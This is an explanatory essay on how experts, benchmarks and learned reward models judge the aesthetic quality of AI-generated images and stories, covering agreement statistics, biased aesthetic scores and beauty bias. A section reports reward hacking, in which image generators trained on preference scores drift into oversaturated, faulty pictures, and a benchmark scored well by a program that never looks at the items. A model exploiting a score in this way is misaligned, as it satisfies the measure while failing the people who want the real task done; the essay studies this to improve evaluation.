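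Five people are also too few to show what kind of disagreement lies behind a W of 0.345. If four evaluators rank four posters in the same order and the fifth reverses it, W falls from 1 to 0.36. A panel with one dissenter can therefore get nearly the same value as a panel whose members all agree only weakly. For a single set of four works, W would have to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Each stage had about six prompts, which makes the figures more stable, but more prompts don't make five people more representative of their profession.

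### Alpha near zero

The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each model at each stage in each domain, which gave 60 values. Twelve are negative and another ten are below 0.1. Only one is above 0.6. For landing pages, ten of the twelve values are below 0.1.

Low alphas like these don't always mean that people disagreed much. Suppose five evaluators rate six posters by one model and give 29 ratings of 4 and one of 5. They agree almost completely, but alpha is exactly 0 because shuffling the ratings at random would also leave a single 5 among the 4s. If a second evaluator gives a 5 to a different poster, alpha drops to about −0.04. The ratings of landing pages at refinement may have had this problem, since every model averaged between 3.9 and 4.4 on every scale.

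An alpha value near zero has at least three possible causes. The evaluators may have different tastes, they may be answering carelessly, or one model's works may be too alike for anyone to tell apart. Alpha can show that the ratings don't support a reliable ordering of that model's works, but not which of these causes is responsible.

A high alpha can help explain a model's results, as it does for brand images at ideation. Gemini 3 Image took 38% of first places there but won only 49% of its pairings, while GPT Image 1.5 took 33% of first places and won 63%. (The main results table labels the first-place shares as pairwise win rates, but they add up to 1 across the four models.) Gemini's images probably varied in quality rather than dividing the designers. Its alpha was 0.59, the second highest of the 60, which suggests that the designers largely agreed on which of its images were good. Judged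 by first places, Gemini also led all three stages for brand images, which complicates the researchers' statement that no model did so in any domain.

### The sponsor and the released data

All five authors list Contra, a marketplace for independent creatives, as an affiliation, and one also lists MIT. Contra describes its Contra Labs division as a human data and evaluation lab that partners with leading AI companies. The division's *Creative Human Data* sales page offers developers access to more than a million creatives for tuning models' "style, tone, and taste". Contra sells professional judgments, so it benefits from the conclusion that no single score can replace them. The conclusion may still be right, and Contra released the data so that others can check it.

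The released files contain fewer records than the paper reports: 3,174 pairwise judgments instead of 5,940, 2,116 ratings instead of 5,940, and 2,247 written responses instead of 3,675. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. Each record in the ratings file covers one work on three scales, which would make 6,348 ratings, more than the paper reports. Counting each pairwise choice twice, once for each work, would also give 6,348. If the researchers counted this way, "15,000 professional judgments" would overstate the number, and the missing written responses would still be unexplained. The number of prompts also differs, with 93 in the main text and 95 in the files.

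### Reliable or steerable

Hopkins and colleagues propose that developers train models to always meet the standards that experts share. When experts disagree, they propose that a model respond to the preferences of whoever is using it instead of aiming at one target. For the theatre's posters, the date should always be legible, but the manager should be able to choose between a painted scene and bare type.

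This is sensible if someone can tell the two kinds of judgment apart. The risk is treating all disagreement as a difference in taste. If evaluators disagree because they were tired, or because a confusing prompt made them guess, there is no preference for the model to respond to. A developer could also dismiss a real fault as a matter of taste because only two of five evaluators noticed it.

One way to separate differences in taste from random inconsistency is to ask the same people again. Two people with identical tastes should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. If designers match one another's choices only 62% of the time but repeat their own 95% of the time, they have different tastes. If they also repeat their own choices only 62% of the time, inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement. Hopkins and colleagues report no repeat test.

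In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 − 0.376/0.5), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Peng and colleagues then trained a separate copy of UIClip, an existing model that scores screen designs, on each designer's choices. The personal copies, with 360 training choices each, correctly predicted 60.2% of their designers' choices on new screens, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on all 7,200 choices. If the designers' disagreements were only random, a designer's past choices would predict their future choices no better than anyone else's would, and the model trained on everyone's choices should have done better because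 it had more data.

Some of the disagreement is therefore taste, but there is little evidence of how much. The difference of 2.7 points amounts to about 65 of the 2,400 test choices. The gain was smaller still when the researchers showed GPT-5 eight examples. It predicted 58.9% of choices with the designer's own examples, 57.6% with pooled ones and 57.7% with none. Even the best method was wrong about 40% of the time, and nobody knows how much of that error comes from taste it failed to learn and how much from designers being inconsistent. Peng and colleagues saw designers change their answers while deciding, but they didn't measure this inconsistency.

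Thirteen designers explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the panel almost evenly. They most often mentioned clean layout and readability, followed by clear buttons and controls, but they used these same criteria to defend opposite choices. They disagreed about whether a screen should show a few options or many, use a light or dark theme, include large decorative pictures, and give one action more prominence than the rest. Professionals can agree that a layout should be clean but disagree about which layout is clean, so a rubric that lists "clean layout" as a criterion would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

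### How the question affects agreement

Some disagreement comes from the form of the question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting). The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition, and also compared paintings in pairs. Agreement (W) averaged 0.697 for the ratings and 0.795 for the pairwise choices. The same people judged the same paintings both ways, so differences in taste between panels can't explain the gap. One reason for it is that people use number scales differently. In Peng and colleagues' study, one designer called the winner "much better" in under 1% of pairs and another did so in over 90%.

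The gap between the two methods tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. A rating scale may therefore exaggerate disagreement most where Hopkins and colleagues expect to find it. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in a smaller study with eight experts, rankings derived from their scores poorly matched their direct comparisons.

Five experts can evidently agree strongly, so panel size alone doesn't explain the low agreement values for landing pages. But Zhao and colleagues' experts each compared a painting with about 24 others, and the paintings ranged from weak to excellent. Four pages written by leading AI models from one prompt give a panel much smaller differences in quality to agree on.

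Where experts agree, researchers can test judgment without collecting votes by planting faults, since they then know the right answer. For *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with professional designers to write 13 rules for damaging a web page in a specific way, such as by spoiling its spacing or typography. A model sees the original page and the damaged one, and has to pick out the damaged version, name the kind of fault and mark where it is. The best of 12 models got all three parts right in 24.7% of cases. Reliability is therefore still a demanding goal for models even where experts agree, and steerability would be a further demand. The same method would work on human panels, since an evaluator who keeps missing planted faults is making errors, whatever their taste.

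### TasteBench and the program that never looks

High agreement can also mislead. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe how their own test, TasteBench, went wrong. Three human experts chose the better-crafted item in each of 250 pairs, which covered visual design, branding, books and technical work such as software diagrams. A model scores by picking the item that most of the experts preferred.

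A program that always picks the first item scores 0.956, because the better item usually comes first, and always does in the book, brand and technical pairs. A second program, which only checks the filenames for a telltale word, scores 0.912. Both faults are easy to fix. On a subset of 107 pairs, shuffling the order lowered the always-first score from 0.916 to 0.495, about the same as guessing.

Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing five AI models, so the first trick no longer worked. The models scored between 0.948 and 0.972. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.956, the same as the program that never looks at the pairs had scored before the shuffling. Without the audit, a reader could not have told the two results apart.

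The third problem, which shuffling couldn't fix, was that the book, brand and technical pairs were too easy. All five models chose correctly on every one, and the human experts had been unanimous on them too. The models' scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, and with 80 pairs the margin of error is around eight points either way. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a domain where every model gets a perfect score as unmeasured rather than solved.

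To ensure that its right answers are trustworthy, TasteBench also filters out pairs unless at least three experts judged them and at least 60% of those experts chose the same item. When three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree, so the 60% rule cannot remove any pairs. It removed none of the 250, and the experts were unanimous on 247. A panel of five would always pass too, because its closest possible split, three to two, is exactly 60%.

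On a larger panel, the filter would start to remove the most contested pairs. Peng and colleagues' 20 designers judged 600 pairs and split ten to ten or eleven to nine on at least 106 of them. The filter would remove all of these, which are the pairs on which the designers argued about light and dark themes or sparse and crowded screens. It would keep the pairs where one option has a visible fault or most designers share a preference. A model could do well on those pairs and still be bad at handling differences in taste. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold "may discard theoretically interesting contested taste".

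Filtering out pairs that split the panel evenly makes sense, since they have no right answer to score against. But a benchmark could keep these pairs and instead ask a model to predict how the panel will split, or what a particular designer will choose, as Peng and colleagues did.

### Models that agree with one another

Because human panels are slow and expensive, people may ask several AI models instead and trust them when they agree. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models agree about Korean pop music. The researchers collected 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 girl groups. Audio models compared songs by the same group, and vision models compared the group's videos with the sound removed. Each model judged every pair in both orders, five times per order, and the researchers used its choices to rank each group's songs or videos.

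The models agreed far more about videos than about songs. W ranged from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos, depending on the group, and from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs. Six model configurations judged the songs and 28 judged the videos, so chance alone would give an average W of about 0.17 for songs and 0.04 for videos. Converting W to the average correlation between two models corrects for this and gives a range of 0.45 to 0.76 for videos and −0.04 to 0.31 for songs. The different numbers of models therefore don't explain the gap, and the raw figures slightly understate it.

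The 28 configurations are far from independent, so their agreement doesn't show that the models have good taste in videos. The configurations come from five model families, and many are the same model in a different size or with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. InternVL3.5 accounts for 12 of them, and two generations of Qwen account for another 12. Wang and colleagues found the strongest agreement within families, although models from different families also agreed substantially.

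Adding judges makes a panel more accurate only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of 27 judges has a 60% chance of picking the video that most people prefer. If they err independently, their majority vote will be right about 86% of the time. If they are 27 copies of one judge, they will always agree but still be right only 60% of the time. The copies will have a W of 1 and the independent judges a much lower W, so the more accurate panel scores lower on agreement.

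Even models from separate companies may share tendencies because they learn from similar data. In this study, the vision models also had the same instructions, which were to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan and to consider choreography, camera work, styling, editing and "production value". If the models can all recognise an expensive-looking video, they might rank the videos similarly for that reason alone.

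Hennessey and colleagues treated agreement among judges as validity only when the judges knew the field. Nobody has shown that these models do, and Wang and colleagues collected no human judgments to compare with the models' rankings. Instead, they compared the models' combined ranking with YouTube views about a week after release for three of the groups. The correlation was 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, and only the correlation for aespa remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Views also depend on marketing and on how famous a group was at the time. Wang and colleagues warn against using the rankings as a substitute for human judgment.

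The low agreement on songs is no evidence of varied musical taste, because even two versions of the same model showed almost no agreement. The average correlation between the standard and reasoning versions of MOSS-4B, a small audio model, was 0.02. For the two versions of Qwen3-Omni it was −0.09. The standard MOSS-4B ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second of 30 songs, while the reasoning version ranked it last. Disagreement this large between two versions of one model is at least as likely to mean that neither can judge songs consistently as that their tastes differ.

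## Image scores learned from people's ratings

The panels described so far judged a few hundred works or pairs each. Developers who want to sort a billion web images, or score every picture a generator makes during training, can't have a panel rate each one. They usually use a model that predicts how people would rate a picture.

### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to make open datasets for AI. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion web images with their captions. To pick out the good-looking ones, Schuhmann built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used a blog post, code repositories and an unlisted YouTube video to work out how he built it.

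The predictor first uses an existing model called CLIP to turn the image into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network then turns those numbers into a score. Training adjusts this network until its scores come close to the average ratings people gave on a scale from 1 to 10. The network's input doesn't include a brief, so the score can't reflect what the picture is for.

Schuhmann trained it on three sets of rated images:

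| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 201 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The photographers gave about 54 million ratings. The enthusiasts gave about 215,000, which is 0.4% of the total, but they rated 40% of the images. For at least half of the images they rated, the "average" score is a single person's rating.

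The ratings also measure different things. The enthusiasts rated each picture on its own, while the photographers judged how good a photo was for a contest theme, such as skyscapes. Photos in contests on grim themes like fear tended to get lower marks, so a model that ignores the theme may learn that grim pictures are bad. The AVA paper argues that a bare score is hard to interpret without its context, so the dataset keeps the full spread of votes for each photo. The paper also found that the photos dividing voters most tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the averages, which hide such divisions.

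Schuhmann chose the network by looking at its results and combined the datasets according to what he called his "subjective taste". He asked for volunteers to improve on the network, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

The predictor became influential anyway. LAION used it to select and publish two sets of images, about 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5 and about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on this data. Researchers also use the predictor to grade AI-generated pictures. If the same predictor selects a generator's training images and grades its output, the grades can't reveal a bias in the selection.

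### Whose taste the predictor learned

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion web images, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They mainly looked at which images scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for "high quality".

In the captions of high-scoring web images, "woman" and "women" were the most over-represented of the identity terms tested, relative to chance, and appeared in 15,706 captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Lesbian" appeared in 20 captions and "non-binary" in none. Images whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely than chance to score high, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely.

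This doesn't prove that the predictor responds to women as such. About half of the high-scoring images came from 25 web domains, including sites where photographers and artists show their work, and portrait photographers may write "woman" in more captions. To isolate the effect, someone would have to change only the person in a picture.

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by Hokusai or Hiroshige. No image passed from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, ancient West Asian art, or the art of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze". But no Greek or Roman work passed either, and the Greek and Roman department had the lowest median score. Many of the departments with no passing images hold vases, statues, armour and instruments, so the predictor's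 higher scores for flat, realistic pictures may explain much of the gap, though the museum data can't separate this explanation from Taylor and colleagues'.

The WikiArt results are easier to interpret because they mostly compare paintings with paintings:

| Works | Number in WikiArt | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 99% |
| All cityscapes | 4,602 | 12% |
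| All portraits | 14,112 | 5% |
| All landscapes | 13,358 | 4% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0% |
| All abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0% |

Cortès and Blanchard painted French street scenes. If WikiArt files all their works as cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that scored high, and without them cityscapes would score high about as often as landscapes do. The preference for realism doesn't depend on those two painters, because none of the nearly 5,000 abstract paintings scored high.

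Taylor and colleagues trace these preferences to the training data, which is mostly photographs, rated by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining the predictor on other ratings. They also argue that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. This overstates his influence on the ratings, nearly all of which came from other people, but the only check on the result that Taylor and colleagues describe was his own visual judgment.

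### Preference models and their raters

Later models learn from choices between pictures instead of marks out of ten. They use Bradley-Terry scoring and take in the prompt as well as the image. PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted versions of CLIP, while the newer HPSv3 builds on a larger model that handles both images and text. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026), developers use such models to filter training data, compare generators, train generators to score higher, and pick the best of several drafts before a user sees any.

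The choice of raters therefore affects every stage. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that almost 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40 years old. Raters had to agree with professional artists on 80% of judgments to take part. The developers then trained only on pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

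The entry test keeps out people who click at random, but it could also exclude someone with a settled liking for harsh or ugly pictures. The agreement rule removes pairs with no clear winner, so it discards differences of taste along with mistakes. TasteBench's agreement filter would have a similar effect on a large panel, but HPSv3's filter shapes what a generator learns to make. HPSv3 will still give different scores to two pictures that people disagree about, although the filter removed the pairs from which it could have learned about such disagreement.

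### How averaging picks a compromise

Suppose the theatre asks equal numbers of subscribers and students to rate three poster styles out of ten:

| Style | Subscribers | Students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted scene | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Bare typography | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Soft-focus photograph | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The photograph has the highest average rating, although it is nobody's favourite. A generator trained on these averages would make soft-focus photographs for everyone, even though the theatre could have pleased both groups by printing two posters.

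Preference pairs give a different result. The audience splits evenly on every pair of styles, so Bradley-Terry scoring gives all three the same score. If subscribers make up 60% of the raters, the photograph still has the highest average rating, at 6 against 5.8 for the painted scene. But the painted scene wins both of its pairings by 60 to 40, so it comes first under Bradley-Terry. The photograph, as the compromise, keeps the highest average until subscribers exceed 62.5% of the raters, while under pairwise scoring the favourite of any majority comes first. An agreement rule as strict as HPSv3's would probably throw out all three pairs.

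Guo and colleagues report that the team behind Flux Krea, an image generator, believed averaging people's preferences produced compromises that make nobody happy, and trained the generator on the team's own taste instead.

### Attractive faces

People can also agree for a reason that has little to do with a picture's quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Participants also rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

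The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that differences in the quality of AI generation could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. One weakness is that the same people gave the rankings and the attractiveness ratings, so a participant who had just ranked a face first had a reason to rate it highly.

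Mannering and colleagues then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. Public leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a competitor gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat. When attractive AI-generated faces (average attractiveness rating 67.9) competed against less attractive real ones (34.1), the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of pairings. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (63.5 against 53.7). The researchers chose the faces to create these gaps, so the simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard but doesn't measure how much it distorts any existing one.

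To test whether preference models had the same bias, they edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. On real photographs, where editing faults can't interfere, the correlation for HPSv3 was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores.

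The exception was ImageReward, for which attractiveness came fourth, at 0.30. Its raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt, while PickScore's raters were told to click the image they personally preferred. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, in line with the experiment on people. Mannering and colleagues also cite the LAION predictor, which showed no clear pattern, as a control without human preference data. It's a poor control, because it learned from millions of people's ratings.

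The bias affects the pictures a generator produces when developers use these scores to steer it. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then tried to raise the HPSv2.1 score by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which it builds a picture. The score rose, but the pictures stopped matching the prompt. A separate model's average attractiveness rating for the faces went from 0.15 out of 1 before the adjustment to 0.87 after it.

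Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same method to study race and sex. When they optimised pictures for PickScore, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. When they used ImageReward or HPS with prompts that didn't mention race, a classifier labelled the person White in more than 80% of the final pictures that had started with a Black person. These experiments optimise the score much further than ordinary use does, but they compare each picture before and after optimisation, which the audit of web captions could not do.

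Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores by estimating how much each score rose with attractiveness and subtracting that amount. This cut the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures from one generator. The correction needs a second model to identify which faces are attractive, and that model also learned from people's labels.

### Whether newer generators have less beauty bias

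Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 image generators from 2022 to 2026 with prompts that never mentioned looks, such as a request for a female Korean pharmacist. They used automated measures of attractiveness to compare the generated people with photographs of real people. The generated people's advantage has shrunk in newer commercial systems. For Midjourney, it fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. In three recent systems from Google and xAI, the generated people scored about the same as real people or lower.

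The 550 human raters disagreed with the automated measures. On a seven-point scale, they rated Midjourney's faces as more attractive than the photographs, by 0.97 points for version 6 and 1.62 points for version 8. For OpenAI's two GPT Image models, the gap fell only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.81. The raters also preferred faces from the three systems for which the automated measures showed no gap. The automated measures were trained on photographs and may not capture what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though Alvero and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

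Whether newer generators have less beauty bias therefore depends on who or what judges the images, and human ratings are the better evidence of what people find attractive. Neither set of results shows how much of the bias comes from preference models, because the training data and system design also changed with each release.

### Pictures that are ugly on purpose

Users sometimes want an unattractive picture. The theatre, for example, might want a bleak, badly lit poster for a play about a bankrupt family. Guo and colleagues tested what happens when such a request conflicts with the aesthetic preferences a system has learned.

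A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions, adding to each two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as murky colours, bad lighting, broken objects or negative emotions. Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each altered caption. A model then judged which picture fitted the altered caption better, and its judgements agreed well with human ratings.

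They then tested whether preference models could pick the picture that the altered prompt described. HPSv3 did so in only 38% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 57% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP, which is trained to match images with text rather than to predict preferences, did so in 91%. Most of the published figures imply that the deliberately ugly picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would have scored close to 100%. CLIP's result is therefore weak evidence that it understood the prompts. HPSv3's result is easier to interpret, because the model usually gave the higher score to the conventional picture even though the prompt described the other one.

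The same happened with photographs from AVA in which the photographers had used blur, grain or harsh exposure on purpose. When the prompt specified those effects, HPSv3 scored clean AI-generated pictures of the same subjects 5.9 points higher on average, on a range of roughly 0 to 15. It was also bad at recognising requested emotions. When Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry and used a prompt that specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19% of the time.

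Some generators had the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained with an earlier HPS model. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the altered prompt matched that prompt no better than its default picture did. It could make happy faces on request but often failed at sad or frightened ones. Flux Krea did best in the Flux family. Google's Nano Banana changed its pictures the most in response to the altered prompts, and Guo and colleagues say it also makes conventional pictures well. A generator can evidently make attractive pictures by default and still follow requests for something else.

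Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the score penalises art that departs from mainstream taste. HPSv3's developers could answer that they built it to predict which of two pictures people would pick, and most people asking for a picture of a man on a bridge may well not want *The Scream*. The low score becomes a mistake when someone treats it as a measure of artistic quality, or uses HPSv3 to train a generator for artists.

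A default taste is reasonable because most prompts are short and leave nearly everything open. Someone who asks for a dog on a beach probably wants a sharp, cheerful picture, and would count blur or a deformed leg as a fault. A generator has to fill the gaps, and filling them with what most people like will disappoint fewer users than any other single choice. The test prompts also came from a language model instead of artists, so they don't show how often real users want ugliness.

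Guo and colleagues accept most of this defence, including that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. They also worry that users who keep getting the same polished look will adjust their taste to it. They compare this to value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer values it was meant to represent. The defence is strong when a prompt leaves the style open, but weak once the user has asked for something bleak.

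### Training on the score

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked what else changed. One reward was an HPS preference score, and another came from a program that detects whether the requested objects are in the picture.

Training on HPS raised both the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but measures of how well the picture matched the prompt got worse. Colours became vivid, then oversaturated and unrealistic. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. Training on the object detector instead produced plain pictures in which the objects were easy to find. None of the rewards prevented physical errors, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

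Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had a visible fault, such as an extra limb. HPS scored the better picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and an aesthetic score did so in only 42%. Training a generator on either score would do little to discourage such faults.

Their benchmark results only partly fit the word "hacking". On a test that GPT-4o graded, HPS training improved the smaller version of Janus-Pro on realism, consistency and aesthetics. For the larger version, the aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The smaller model may have had more room to improve before its training started to exploit the score.

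Combining HPS with the object detector helped somewhat, but the pictures remained oversaturated. Hong and colleagues then asked a vision-language model whether each picture contained unrealistic faults, and rewarded those for which it answered no. They refined the prompt using about 200 example pictures, and the model chose the better picture in 80% of the test pairs. Adding this reward to HPS training raised the larger generator's realism grade from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic grade from 0.65 to 0.58. The method is a good remedy for extra limbs, which nearly everyone counts as an error, but it doesn't correct a narrow taste.

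### Rubrics, penalties and personal scores

Rubrics can show what the score rewards. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) starts with 256 preference pairs and asks a vision-language model to explain why people preferred each winner. The model turns its explanations into general rules, and a judge model scores every picture on every rule. A statistical procedure then keeps the rules that best predict people's choices and gives each a weight. Pairs that the rules get wrong are used to write new rules. The final reward is the weighted sum of a picture's scores on the remaining rules.

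In one example, the prompt was for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still got a high score, while one trained on the rubric drew only the hat and the snowball. On a set of short prompts, training on HPSv3 lowered a generator's overall result from 61.0% to 58.8%, while training on the rubric raised it to 62.7%. Thirty people compared pictures from the original generator and three trained versions, and chose the rubric version 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

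Those gains mostly concern whether a picture follows its prompt. The rubric was not always better at predicting preferences. With a small judge model, it predicted 63.9% of choices in HPSv3's test data, against 74.0% for HPSv3. The rubric also comes from the same kind of preference data, and the procedure favours starting pairs with a clear winner, so it too underrepresents contested taste. The rubric's advantage is that a person can read its rules and delete one, such as a rule that pictures should be cheerful.

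Another approach relies on the usual penalty for drifting from the generator's original behaviour. With that penalty, the best possible result of training follows a simple formula:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

Here p₀(x) is how likely the original generator was to make picture x, R(x) is the picture's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original generator makes a natural-looking poster 100 times as often as a garish one, but the garish one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the natural poster is still about 37 times as likely as the garish one. With β at 0.1, the garish poster becomes about 220 times as likely as the natural one. The penalty limits how much a faulty score can distort the generator's output, but it also limits real improvements.

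He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to get the benefit at a lower cost. Their method penalises only about 10% of pictures, those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other scores. It also updates the original generator used for comparison, and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from others made for the same prompt. They tested it on rewards for accurate lettering and for composition, not on an aesthetic score. These are the results for lettering after 600 steps:

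| Training | Lettering accuracy | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Training with GARDO taught lettering as well as training without a penalty did, and kept the other two measures near their original level. GARDO's reward for variety is especially relevant to a theatre that doesn't want eight identical posters. But the method identifies suspicious pictures by checking whether other scores disagree about them. If all the scores are biased towards attractive faces, they will agree and the bias will go unpenalised. HPSv3 is also an odd choice for protecting quality, given how it scores paintings.

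Personalized scores would change whose taste the score represents, which rubrics and penalties do not. The theatre could have one score for subscribers and another for students. There is still little evidence that personalized scores work. Peng and colleagues' personal models of designers' choices beat the pooled model only narrowly. Guo and colleagues mention a proposal to give each user a small add-on to the generator, but note that its creators did not test it on deliberately degraded pictures. Personalized scores are also learned, so a generator could exploit them in the same ways.

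### Whether a picture suits the occasion

A picture can be beautiful, free of faults and to the client's taste, and still be wrong for its purpose. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approved a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its silhouette and material. Its 301 test cases each pair an image with a planned use, such as an exhibition or an advertisement, and the model usually has to judge whether the image is suitable.

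All four models specialised for judging aesthetics scored below 30%, while the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.69%. Always answering no would have been right on 62% of the yes-or-no cases, but the specialised models answered yes to between 59% and 77% of them. Their scores are far below chance, which suggests that many of the cases involve pictures whose looks are misleading.

Two of the specialists did significantly better than the general models they were built from, and the other two did about the same, so these results are not evidence that aesthetic training ruins a model's sense of occasion. The specialists started from weak models, and learning to critique pictures didn't teach them enough about culture to make up for it.

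The strong models' answers also need checking. Hu and colleagues made 36 altered images, changing only the detail that made a picture unsuitable, so that the right answer went from no to yes. GPT-5.2, which had scored 71% on the main test, changed its answer from no to yes for 13 of them. If the theatre asked a general model whether a poster suits *The Cherry Orchard*, it would probably get a better answer than any aesthetic score could give. It should still ask which detail the model is relying on, then change that detail and ask again whether the poster suits the play.

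## Reward models and model judges for stories

The theatre manager can judge a poster at a glance, but she would have to read a story to judge it. This makes judgments of fiction slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use those that readers have already left online. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with about 19 million subscribers. One user posts an idea for a story, others write stories based on it, and anyone can vote for the ones they like.

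### How votes became labels

Fein and colleagues paired stories and treated the one with more votes as the winner. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts were within 25% of each other. Earlier stories have more time to gather votes, so they kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

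The filters left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing. They mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs chosen regardless of posting time, and its test accuracy levelled off at 65%. Another model, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the posting-time rule but no correction for length, reached 70% but was strongly biased toward the longer story.

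The best reward models trained on the filtered pairs picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training, scored 73%. Several other large models scored about 70%, and the small open models scored between 58% and 66%.

With 2,480 pairs, a gap of five points is unlikely to be luck. But the trained models were trained on tens of thousands of examples of what this forum's users like, so they may have learned those users' tastes without becoming better judges of fiction. The untrained judges had a little help of this kind too. Three of the six prompts the researchers tried told the judge to predict votes on Reddit, and the researchers used whichever prompt worked best for each family of models.

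### What Reddit votes measure

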